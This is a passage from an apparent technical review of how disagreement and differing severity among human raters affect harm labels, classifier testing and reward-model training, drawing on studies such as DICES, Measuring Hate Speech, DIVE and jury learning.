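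Majority labels also make a classifier overconfident. If 60% of raters would flag a reply, a majority of nine random raters will flag it 73% of the time. A classifier trained on such majorities learns to predict about 73%, though a random rater has a 60% chance of flagging the reply. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on all the labels had better-calibrated probabilities and made fewer errors than those trained on majority labels.

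The result reverses if the classifier's assumptions are wrong. Adding raters per case then stops improving the classifier trained on separate labels, while the one trained on majority labels continues to improve at its slower rate. Majority vote is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who does not trust any model of the raters. The theory assumes that all raters share the same dividing line between the two categories and differ only in how often they err on either side of it. It therefore does not cover raters with different thresholds, which is an important gap for safety work.

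### More raters or more cases?

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide whether to buy several labels for each case or a single label for more cases. The evidence on training is mixed. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2008 experiment in which repeated labels worked better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy, and a 2021 experiment in which new cases worked better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels.

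A related choice is whether to buy many cheap labels or fewer good ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (a 2024 study of fine-tuning) priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, and averaged results over five binary tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, buying only high-quality ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. The boundaries depend on these invented prices, but the pattern makes sense, because a small budget buys too few high-quality labels to train on and a large one buys enough that weak labels add little.

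For testing, Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per case is best for finding out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate, provided the budget is large enough. Suppose the budget pays for 1,500 labels and each rater is right 80% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three labels per case raises the accuracy of the test labels to 89.6%, which makes the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores 1.32 times as large. But it also cuts the number of cases from 1,500 to 500, which makes the random variation in that gap about 1.73 times as large and outweighs the gain. A numerical search through more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller budgets.

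The proof assumes that, for each case, a randomly chosen rater is more likely than not to give the right answer, which Dorner and Hardt define as the majority view of the whole population of raters. It also assumes a new random rater for every label, so differences in thresholds count as noise and tend to cancel out over many cases. If one strict person labelled the entire test set, that person's severity would not cancel out, and the test could favour whichever classifier was equally strict.

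According to Dorner and Hardt, several labels per case may still be better if the cases are expensive, if the developer needs to know a classifier's exact accuracy, or if the worse classifier has learned the raters' mistakes, for instance by training on part of the test set. It is an open question whether the result holds for more than two categories. Repeated labelling might also be more competitive if developers collected a third label only when the first two disagree.

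Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, question whether the majority view is the right target. They recommend comparing a classifier with one rater at a time and averaging the scores, unless there is an objectively right answer and a mistake on an obvious case is no worse than a mistake on a borderline one.

Their method gives more weight to clear cases. If 90% of raters consider a comment abusive, a classifier that agrees scores 0.9 on average and one that disagrees scores 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If only 60% consider it abusive, the difference is 0.2. Scoring against the majority label would count both mistakes equally. The method also lowers the highest possible score, because no classifier can agree with raters who disagree with each other. If the average majority is 80%, even a classifier that always matches the majority will score only 80%.

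When an objective answer exists and all mistakes are equally serious, Resnick and colleagues recommend checking against the true answers, such as biopsy results for a suspected tumour. Without those answers, no panel size is guaranteed to rank classifiers correctly. Resnick and colleagues show that a single rater can rank two classifiers correctly while a panel of three reverses the order.

If each case gets only one label, a rater model has no cases labeled by more than one rater. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample, to find out whether the instructions are clear and whether raters disagree for systematic reasons. That sample could also provide the shared cases a rater model lacks, and the rest of the budget could go towards new cases with one label each.

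## Safety and harm labels

Several research teams have measured how much people differ in where they draw the line between harmless and harmful content, and a few have adjusted safety labels to remove these differences. But there is hardly any evidence that the adjusted labels are better than plain averages or majority votes, because researchers have rarely compared them against an independent standard.

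### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built a scale that runs from supportive comments about a social group to calls for genocide. Their corpus, Measuring Hate Speech, contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The raters judged each comment on ten criteria, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised a group and whether it called for violence. Most criteria had five possible answers.

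The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model, in which a criterion is difficult if a comment has to be very hateful before raters endorse it. On the model's log-odds (logit) scale, difficulty ranged from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for calls for genocide. A rater's severity has the same direction as difficulty. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which places AI raters on the same scale, points out that a more severe rater therefore reports less hate. A strict content moderator would have a low severity in this model.

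Each rater judged 26 comments, of which 20 were new and six came from a shared reference set that covered the whole scale. A new comment normally had four raters, while each reference comment had between 500 and 1,200. Because raters had comments in common, they were all connected in one network, with at most six links between any two points. Each comment was rated on ten criteria, so a rater could give up to 260 answers, which is plenty for estimating a single severity for that rater. However, the 260 answers are not separate pieces of evidence, because the criteria overlap in content. For example, answers on violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93.

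The correction changes the scores more when the raters differ more in severity. The comments' scores had a standard deviation of about 2 logits. If the raters' severities had a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average severity of four randomly assigned raters would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the corrected and uncorrected scores would correlate at about 0.97. Most comments would keep roughly the same rank, but about one in 20 would have a panel at least one logit stricter or more lenient than average.

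### Removing poor raters

Because the Rasch model can't give careless raters less weight, Kennedy and colleagues removed them. They first checked how often each rater said a comment was about a social group. At least six of the 26 comments were about a group, and the researchers expected about 18 to be. Many raters identified a group in only one comment, perhaps because answering "none" let them skip most of the remaining questions. The researchers excluded anyone who identified a group in fewer than 20% of comments.

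They also used infit mean-square, which compares the randomness in a rater's answers with the amount the model predicts. A value of 1 is normal. Higher values suggest erratic answers, and lower ones suggest that the rater favoured certain options regardless of the comment. The researchers excluded raters below 0.37 or above 1.9. These two checks removed 24% of the raters. Further checks, including completion time, location and skipped questions, left 7,619 raters, about two-thirds of the original number.

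Excluding raters at a cutoff is cruder than estimating their reliability, because a rater with an infit of 1.89 has full weight while one with 1.91 has none. The researchers also removed raters with extreme severities, although the model was supposed to correct for severity. A careful rater with unusual views about which comments are worst could fail the infit check, whether or not those views are mistaken.

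### Training a classifier on the corrected score

Kennedy and colleagues then trained language models to estimate a comment's score from its text. Some predicted the score directly. Others used the text and a rater's severity to predict that rater's answer on each criterion, and the Rasch model converted the predicted answers into a score. These predicted answers help explain a high score, for example by showing that the model predicted raters would find the comment dehumanising. The best versions of both approaches produced estimates that correlated at about 0.84 with the scores of comments not used in training. The toxicity classifier from Google's Perspective, a standard benchmark, reached 0.66.

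These results do not show that correcting for severity helped. The researchers judged every classifier by how well it predicted the corrected score, so those trained on that score had an advantage over Perspective, which Google had trained for a different purpose. It would be fairer to train the same language model once on corrected scores and once on plain averages of the same answers, then compare both models' predictions with labels from an independent source.

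Kennedy and colleagues also compared the corrected score with raters' agreement on a single yes-or-no question about hate speech. The correlation was 0.60, so the simpler measure explained 36% of the variation in the score. They concluded that the continuous score contains about three times as much information as the yes-or-no measure. But the score combines ten criteria, so most of the extra information may come from asking more questions. Comparing the corrected score with an uncorrected average of all ten would isolate the effect of the severity correction.

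### Severity in the DICES ratings

DICES, the dataset that Oesterling and colleagues analysed, contains 350 chatbot conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies. All 123 raters judged every conversation. Niu and colleagues randomly selected five raters and 100 conversations, then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to those raters' answers on six criteria: harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, violations of policy guidelines and an overall safety verdict. Raters could answer "no", "unsure" or "yes", where "yes" meant the problem was present.

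The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a gap of 2.49 logits. A gap that size multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers by about 12. For the same conversation and criterion, if the rater at one end chose "unsure" over "no" 10% of the time, the rater at the other end would do so about 57% of the time.

The rater with the highest severity, 1.66, reported the least harm, because this model counts low ratings as severe. A safety team that wanted fewer false alarms could therefore mistakenly retrain its "most severe" rater, who raises the fewest alarms.

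All five raters had infit values close to 1, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap. But they may still have been answering different questions. Oesterling and colleagues found signs in DICES of raters judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. A rater who always did this could still have an infit value close to 1 and just seem quick to report harm.

"Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked much like a yes-or-no question. Niu and colleagues suggest defining "unsure" more clearly or dropping it.

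The sample covers only about 1% of the judgments in DICES, and five other raters could have had a much narrower or wider range of severities. Niu and colleagues did not test the corrected scores against an outside criterion. Such a test could not have shown that the corrected scores rank better than the average, because the two rankings are identical in a complete design like this one.

### Is harm a single scale?

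A single corrected score makes sense only if the criteria measure the same underlying quality. Niu and colleagues concluded that their six criteria did not. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of criteria that rise and fall together, suggested three dimensions, and a model with only one dimension fitted poorly. Misinformation and political affiliation had little connection with the other four criteria.

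If harm has several dimensions, the total score can rank replies in an order few people would defend. Suppose "no" counts as zero points, "unsure" as one and "yes" as two. A reply with a dangerous medical falsehood might get "yes" for misinformation and overall safety and "no" on the other four criteria, for a total of four points. A vague reply that gets "unsure" on all six criteria would total six points, so the model would rank it as more harmful.

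The severity correction can also fail when a rater's severity varies by criterion. For example, a rater might be one logit quicker than average to report bias and one logit slower to report misinformation. These differences cancel out, so a model with one severity per rater estimates this rater's severity as average and makes no correction. The odds that the rater reports a problem are then off by a factor of about 2.7, too high for bias and too low for misinformation. If the rater is quick to report bias but average on everything else, the model will spread the correction over all the criteria, including those that need none.

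The evidence for several dimensions in DICES is weaker than Niu and colleagues suggest. The largest pattern accounted for 27% of the variation that the Rasch model left unexplained, equivalent to about 1.6 of the six criteria. This is below 2, the value they cite as a common warning sign of an extra dimension. The factor analysis is stronger evidence, but its first factor was more than four times as large as the second. With only five raters, one person's unusual reading of a criterion could also produce what looks like an extra dimension.

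A single scale is easier to defend for hate speech than for safety in general. Kennedy and colleagues' ten criteria all correlated positively with one another, between 0.31 and 0.93, and their difficulties followed the expected order. A comment that calls for genocide is almost always disrespectful too, but a false medical claim need not be biased or political. A developer who wants to correct general safety labels would probably do better to estimate a separate score, and separate rater severities, for each type of harm. This requires more ratings from each person, particularly for rare types of harm.

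### Graded harm ratings from larger panels

Larger studies confirm that people differ, though most do not separate differences in thresholds from differences in perception. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown to raters with its prompt. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and each rated about 50 images on a five-point scale. Agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided earlier raters.

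The average differences between broad demographic groups were small. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57. Both gaps were smaller when raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image.

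Small differences can still change labels near a cut-off. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and averaged their ratings. Among the 450 bias-related images, panels of Black raters, of Latino raters and of South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would pass. A lower threshold for harm in general could explain why South Asian raters also flagged more violent and sexually explicit images than others did. The youngest raters stood out only on bias, which is harder to explain with a single shift in thresholds, unless more of the bias-related images happened to lie near the cut-off.

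The DIVE team also compared the crowd with raters trained in safety policy, who missed many bias-related images that the crowd considered harmful. The comparison used the crowd's most common rating, without correcting for severity. The team asked each person about harm to themselves and harm to others and counted the higher answer, which makes the crowd seem quicker to see harm. The comparison therefore tests whether the policy raters match the crowd, not whether a rater model improves the crowd's labels.

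In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers gave everyone the same example for each end of the scale, such as a question about the weather for 0. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Knowing a person's traits therefore seems to be a poor substitute for seeing how that person rates.

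Li and colleagues also tested how well language models could predict individual ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's own ratings, its predictions for new prompts were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when it was given the panel's average ratings instead. People's rating habits are thus stable enough to be useful for prediction. But GPT-4.1 might have learned that someone gives high numbers to everything, which is a matter of thresholds, or that the person worries most about children, which is not. The test also used each person's own ratings as the right answer, so it cannot show whether correcting those ratings would bring them closer to the truth.

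### How ratings respond to rising harm

Raters who use a scale well should give higher ratings as content becomes more harmful. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) call this "responsiveness to severity", where severity means the seriousness of the harm, not the rater's strictness. They compared each demographic group's ratings, from 0 to 4, with a safe-or-unsafe reference label. They measured ordering by checking whether each step up the scale makes an "unsafe" reference label more likely, and separation by checking whether unsafe cases get higher ratings than safe ones.

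The results for DIVE depended on who supplied the reference. When policy-trained raters supplied it, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When the rest of the crowd supplied it, Black groups had the lowest scores for both ordering and separation. A model that infers reliability from agreement with the panel would therefore tend to give Black raters less weight, even though their scores were not notably low when compared with the trained raters.

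Mishra and colleagues object that item response models place everyone on one latent scale and treat a group's different view of harm as error. The DIVE results support that concern, but Mishra and colleagues' own ordering measure does not fully separate perception from thresholds either. By their formula, a group that perfectly separates the reference's safe and unsafe cases scores 1 if its dividing line falls near the middle of its five-point scale. A group that separates the cases just as accurately, but gives every safe case a 0 and every unsafe case a 1 or more, scores only 0.67 because its thresholds are different.

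### Testing corrected labels

In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked veterinarians and veterinary students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much harm each of 4,068 AI-generated claims could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people rated each claim. Their agreement was 0.47, compared with 0.62 on the simpler question of whether a cited source supported the claim. In the project's formula for scoring AI answers, an unsupported claim with a harm rating of 5 counts about 1.7 times as much as one rated 4, so a slight difference in where raters place the threshold between 4 and 5 could change an answer's score considerably.

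Kartáč and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model to combine the experts' ratings, then measured how closely their automated scoring system matched the experts. A close match is evidence that the system can imitate expert judgment, but it does not show that the Rasch model combined the ratings better than averaging would have.

In *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013) used two sets of ordinal relevance ratings for search results to test a model that estimates raters' expertise and the difficulty of each case. The model did at least as well as existing methods, and raters who answered at random affected it less than they affected the mean, median or majority vote. This supports giving unreliable raters less weight, but it is not evidence that correcting for different thresholds improves harm labels.

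Researchers could run a partial test with existing data. DICES and PluriHarms have complete designs, so the full panel's average can serve as a reference ranking. They could keep three randomly chosen ratings per case, combine them separately by averaging, by majority vote and with a rater model, and see which method comes closest to the reference ranking. If the rater model came closest, developers could get equally good labels from fewer ratings.

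If the full panel makes the same mistake, such as overlooking a dangerous drug interaction, detecting it requires a standard from outside the panel. For medical advice, that standard could be a review by pharmacists with access to the clinical evidence. Bias and offensiveness have no comparable standard, so developers would first have to decide whose judgment the labels should match.

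## When a different threshold reflects a different value

Correcting for strictness makes sense if strictness is only a habit, as with a teacher who never gives full marks. But some people rate content as more harmful because they believe it does more damage than others think. Researchers disagree about whether adjusting for this removes an error or a legitimate opinion.

### Two views of disagreement

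The measurement view is that all raters are observing the same thing. Kennedy and colleagues treated hate speech as a single continuous scale and a rater's severity as a nuisance to remove from the score. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition requires invariance, which here means that the comparison between two comments should not depend on who rated them. When ratings violate this requirement, researchers in that tradition question the ratings or the questionnaire instead of switching to a more flexible model.

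Kartáč and colleagues found that veterinary experts had substantially different thresholds when rating how much harm false claims could do, which the researchers attributed to different uses of the scale. But they also describe severity as a rater's sensitivity to potential harm, with more severe raters reporting more harm. A vet might be sensitive because of cases they have seen in practice, and adjusting for severity would then remove the effect of that experience.

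Researchers who call themselves perspectivists argue that on contested questions, the spread of judgments is itself the finding. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) describe a sentence linking a group of drugs to a disease. Some raters thought it described a cause and others a side effect, and Aroyo and Welty considered both readings reasonable. They found that raters disagreed more about vague sentences than clear ones, so recording only the most popular answer would hide how clear each sentence was.

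Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that it makes sense to assume a single right answer for some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank uses "error" only for slips such as lapses of attention and calls other plausible differences "human label variation". A literature review by Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) goes further and calls the single-truth approach a fallacy that treats disagreement as technical noise.

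*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. The weak version collects many ratings of each case but reduces them to one label, so a V-Dem-style model would count as weak. The strong version keeps every rating through training and testing. Basile and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, citing a study in which chance-adjusted agreement on ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25. This example shows that low agreement is weak evidence of differing values, since the slides may be hard to read.

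### What happens to a consistent minority

Suppose five people rate many chatbot replies for harm. Four judge by danger (how likely someone is to get hurt), and the fifth judges by contempt (how demeaning the reply is). All five are careful, with a typical error of 0.5 on scales where the replies have a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous replies tend to be somewhat more demeaning, with a correlation of 0.5.

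With enough ratings, V-Dem's model will treat danger as the latent value, because danger explains everything the raters' answers have in common. The fifth rater's perceptions correlate only 0.45 with danger, so the model estimates this rater's discrimination as 0.5, compared with 2 for each of the others. A perception's weight is the square of the rater's discrimination. The table compares the fifth rater with two possible replacements.

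| Fifth rater | Thresholds | Discrimination | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges danger carefully but reports more harm | lower than the others' | 2 | 4 |
| Judges danger carelessly, with a typical error of 2 | similar | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Judges contempt carefully | similar | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The strict rater's ranking of the replies keeps full weight, but this person's opinion about where serious harm begins no longer affects the scores. The rater who judges by contempt has about 1.5% of the panel's total weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the careful judge of contempt and the careless judge of danger produce the same pattern of ratings, so no amount of data from this panel would distinguish them.

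A many-facet Rasch model gives the rater who judges contempt the same weight as the others, unless the researchers exclude people whose answers fit the model poorly, as Kennedy and colleagues did. Dawid–Skene and MACE would estimate that this rater's answers have little to do with the truth and give them little influence. Under majority vote, the other four raters outvote this one whenever they agree on a different answer.

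The minority can be detected if it has more than one member. The perceptions of two careful judges of contempt would have a correlation of 0.8, but a model that tracks danger would predict a correlation of only 0.2. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a measure of how closely two raters agree after adjusting for their other rating habits, which could help find such pairs. Aroyo and Welty use a simpler check, labeling a rater low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with anyone else. A lone judge of contempt would therefore fail a perspectivist quality check too.

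### A score still needs a cutoff

Even if everyone accepts the latent scores, a developer who has to block or allow a reply needs a cutoff, and the model does not supply one. Suppose five raters start calling replies seriously harmful at 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 on a 0-to-10 scale, and one reply has a latent score of 5.5. The reply is acceptable if the cutoff is the raters' average threshold, 5.6, but seriously harmful if the cutoff is their median threshold, 5, which is what majority vote applies. Dropping the most lenient rater lowers the average to 5, and the reply then counts as seriously harmful under the average too.

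More ratings would give more precise estimates of how harmful the reply is and where the raters' thresholds lie, but would not determine which cutoff to use. The cutoff is a policy choice, and it may reasonably differ between a chatbot for children and a tool for emergency doctors. The developer must also decide how to act under uncertainty. If allowing a seriously harmful reply is nine times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the developer should block any reply with more than a 10% chance of being above the cutoff.

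Selecting the raters is also a policy choice. If four of the five raters had judged by contempt, the same model would have produced a scale that measured contempt and given little weight to the rater worried about danger.

### Same words, different labels

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for differing thresholds in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and marked the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on about half of the posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was offensive or hate speech.

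That share is higher than it would be if disagreements were spread evenly over the possible label combinations, but it does not prove that raters had different thresholds. Muhumuza and colleagues also found that disagreement was most common on posts with a majority label of "offensive". Random error could produce the same result, because "offensive" is the middle category and raters can err in either direction.

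The marked words are better evidence of how raters read a post. When two raters split between "offensive" and "hate speech", they usually marked much the same text. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. This overlap makes it unlikely that most of these raters had misread the post, but they could still have been unsure where the line between the two labels was, and might have chosen differently on another day.

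Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate thresholds from noise. However, 106 of the raters each labelled at least 50 training posts. Fitting a rater model to those labels could show whether the same people consistently chose "hate speech" for borderline posts. A stable tendency would rule out pure noise, though it would not show whether the person had a principled view or had misunderstood the definition.

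The researchers also trained three classifiers, one on majority labels, one on the share of raters who chose each label, and one on individual raters' labels. All three did much worse on disputed posts, and the one trained on individual raters' labels did worst, with an accuracy of 54.5%. But the researchers counted the majority label as correct, so a classifier that represented outvoted raters well would have scored lower for doing so.

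They suggest replacing the choice between "offensive" and "hate speech" with a graded scale of harm, which they expect to reduce disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer scales produce more variable ratings than yes-or-no labels. A graded scale would still show where each rater's thresholds lie.

### Predicting the distribution of labels

Another option is to report how the raters split. If three raters call a comment moderate and two call it severe, the classifier should predict 60% moderate and 40% severe.

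Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested this on 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five raters considered cyberbullying. All five agreed on the level of seriousness for only 4.1% of them. They measured predictions with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gaps between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. Because five people are only a sample of possible raters, the researchers estimated that even a perfect model would score about 0.069.

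| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Reducing that model's overconfidence | 0.182 |
| Adjusting its probabilities to match the raters' label shares | 0.144 |
| Training on the label shares, then adjusting | 0.137 |

Predicting distributions takes little extra data or modeling. Most of the improvement came from making an existing model less confident, which required no information about how raters had disagreed. The third method needs only 12 extra numbers for the whole dataset, and it worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it to one label per comment.

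Training on label shares is less useful for finding the particular comments that divide people. The models' uncertainty was barely better than chance at distinguishing contested comments from clear ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Majority Labels Hide*, using 6,731 Arabic comments that raters had checked for sexism. Training on label shares brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments but made them worse on unanimous ones, and it did not reliably identify which comments were contested.

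A distribution also does not show who disagrees, so a single prediction for everyone cannot represent two groups that answer differently. Bisharat and colleagues examined this in a separate dataset about irony, where the majority answer among men differed from the majority answer among women on 26% of the texts. A model that predicted the distribution came closer to both groups' labels than a majority-trained model with adjusted probabilities. But it still fitted women's labels less well than men's, and the gap was essentially unchanged (0.038 compared with 0.037).

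The raw distribution also reflects careless answers and chance differences in who rated the case. If half of all possible raters would call a comment severe, the share in a random panel of five will typically differ from the true share by about 22 percentage points. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of answers in their task became stable only with about 15 raters per sentence.

### Separate estimates for each group

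In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to separate group differences from carelessness. Their model extends MACE by giving each case a true label for each group of raters, so a woman who disagrees with most men but agrees with other women can still count as competent.

In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered the minority's labels much better when the groups often disagreed, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. But the simulated raters followed NUTMEG's assumptions, so the test favoured NUTMEG.

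Recovering a small group's labels takes many ratings per case. For a group that made up 30% of the raters, five ratings per case were enough to recover 92% of its labels. For a group that made up 10%, it would have taken more than 15. With random assignment and five raters per case, about 59% of cases would have no rater from the smaller group. Deliberately assigning some of its members to each case would take fewer ratings than enlarging every panel.

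Ivey and colleagues then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. NUTMEG's labels helped the classifiers predict how each group would judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers suggest that people disagreed as individuals, for example over whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word was offensive. NUTMEG still treats someone who disagrees with their own demographic group as incompetent. Grouping people by how they rate might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

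### Juries and voting rules

A developer can also decide openly whose opinions should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then draws many such juries from the dataset's raters, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

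Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design 12-person juries. The 16 juries they could analyse reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that were more divisive than usual. Some of these reversals may not have resulted from the choice of jurors, because the jury system also predicted average ratings more accurately than the standard classifier when the mix of raters stayed the same. Using the same system to compare the moderators' juries with juries that matched the original dataset would have isolated the effect of juror choice.

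The result also depended on the cutoff Gordon and colleagues used, which counted a comment as toxic if its score reached "slightly toxic". A higher cutoff would have changed which decisions the juries reversed. Jury learning needs a record of who gave each rating and, for juries defined by demographics, personal information about the raters. It also gives considerable power to whoever picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and recommend publishing the jury's composition.

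Basile and colleagues suggest borrowing from social choice theory, the study of rules for combining people's rankings into a collective decision. Rankings avoid the problem of thresholds, but reasonable rules for combining them can give different results. Suppose three raters rank three replies X, Y, Z from most to least harmful, while two rank them Y, Z, X. In head-to-head votes, X beats each of the others by three to two, so it ranks as the most harmful. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, Y ranks as the most harmful, with seven points to X's six.

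A developer has to choose between such rules based on principles. Basic versions of both rules also give careless and careful rankings equal weight, and neither determines whether even the most harmful reply is bad enough to block.

### Replies from the measurement side

Defenders of rater models can answer that a developer who adjusts for thresholds could still publish the estimates, compare them between groups or use them to set the cutoff. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presents Rasch measurement as a tool for perspectivism.

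A rater model can also estimate how opinion would divide if everyone had rated the case. In the earlier example, three of the five raters have thresholds below 5.5, so apart from random error, 60% would call the reply seriously harmful. The model can make this estimate even if only two of the five saw the reply, and unlike the raw distribution, the estimate does not depend on which two. However, the model captures only differences in thresholds, so it would still misrepresent the rater who judges by contempt.

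A second reply is that nobody can treat all disagreement as meaningful. Aroyo and Welty remove low-quality raters, and Plank calls for better ways to distinguish error from real differences of opinion, as do Basile and colleagues. Keeping every label avoids silencing a careful minority, but it also preserves the answers of people who clicked at random.

Whether a dissenting answer is an error also depends on what the developer asked. A rater who was asked to apply a written policy makes a mistake by following a different principle, however reasonable, but the same answer is correct if the task was to give a personal opinion. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training when raters misunderstand the task, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. They add that the last two cases often overlap, because clarifying a word such as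 "offensive" can mean taking a side.

When two principles are relevant, a developer can ask raters about each one. If all five raters scored danger and contempt separately, the fifth rater's judgments of contempt would no longer look like errors about danger. The developer would still have to decide how much each kind of harm should count.

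## Preference labels and reward models

Developers usually train reward models on choices between two responses rather than on scores, so a rater's severity matters much less. Raters still differ in reliability, and these differences can distort a reward model even when most raters pick the better response.

### The standard loss

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. The usual way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

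P(A preferred to B) = logistic(reward of A − reward of B)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any gap into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −ln logistic(reward of chosen response − reward of rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point lower.

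These formulas do not include the rater's identity. When raters have different habits, the reward model fits the average of their choice probabilities (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, 2026).

### Severity cancels in a choice

Suppose a rater perceives the quality of two responses as q_A and q_B but marks everything down by s, the rater's severity. The rater then compares q_A − s with q_B − s, and the difference is q_A − q_B for any s. Severity cancels for the same reason when every rater scores every case.

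A rater's strictness cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both responses. Someone who is harder on long answers than on short ones carries that bias into every comparison between them. A habit of picking the response on the left does not cancel out either. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes FactorBT, a 2019 model that estimates how strongly each rater responds to irrelevant features such as position on the screen.

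Differences in rater severity also affect preference labels if raters score responses separately and a developer converts the scores into preferences. Suppose a strict rater would give two replies 3 and 4 out of 5, and a lenient rater would give both 5. The strict rater's scores would yield a preference for the second reply, but the lenient rater's would yield a tie. If different raters score the two replies, as can happen in any sparse design, the worse reply can even win.

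### Ties and degrees of preference

Thresholds matter again once raters can call a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, a margin m determines how readily they do so:

P(A wins) = logistic(gap − m)

P(B wins) = logistic(−gap − m)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Suppose A is better by 0.5. A rater with a margin of 0.2 picks A 57% of the time, B 33% and a tie 9%. A rater with a margin of 1 picks A 38% of the time, B 18% and a tie 44%. If a developer discards the ties, A makes up 63% of the first rater's remaining choices and 67% of the second's. The second rater then looks slightly more reliable, although both perceive the responses equally well. *E^3mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, estimates each rater's reliability but uses one tie margin for everyone, so it can't represent this difference.

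Raters can also have different thresholds for degrees of preference. Two raters may both perceive a quality gap of 1.5 between two responses, but one calls a response "much better" when the gap exceeds 1 and the other only when it exceeds 2. They would then choose different labels even though they agree on which response is better. This could partly explain why one of the contractors behind HelpSteer3-Preference reported stronger preferences than the other.

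Developers have mostly handled graded preferences with fixed numbers chosen by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such methods. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, trying values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for preferences from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. A third method treats the grades as probabilities, such as 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a negligible one.

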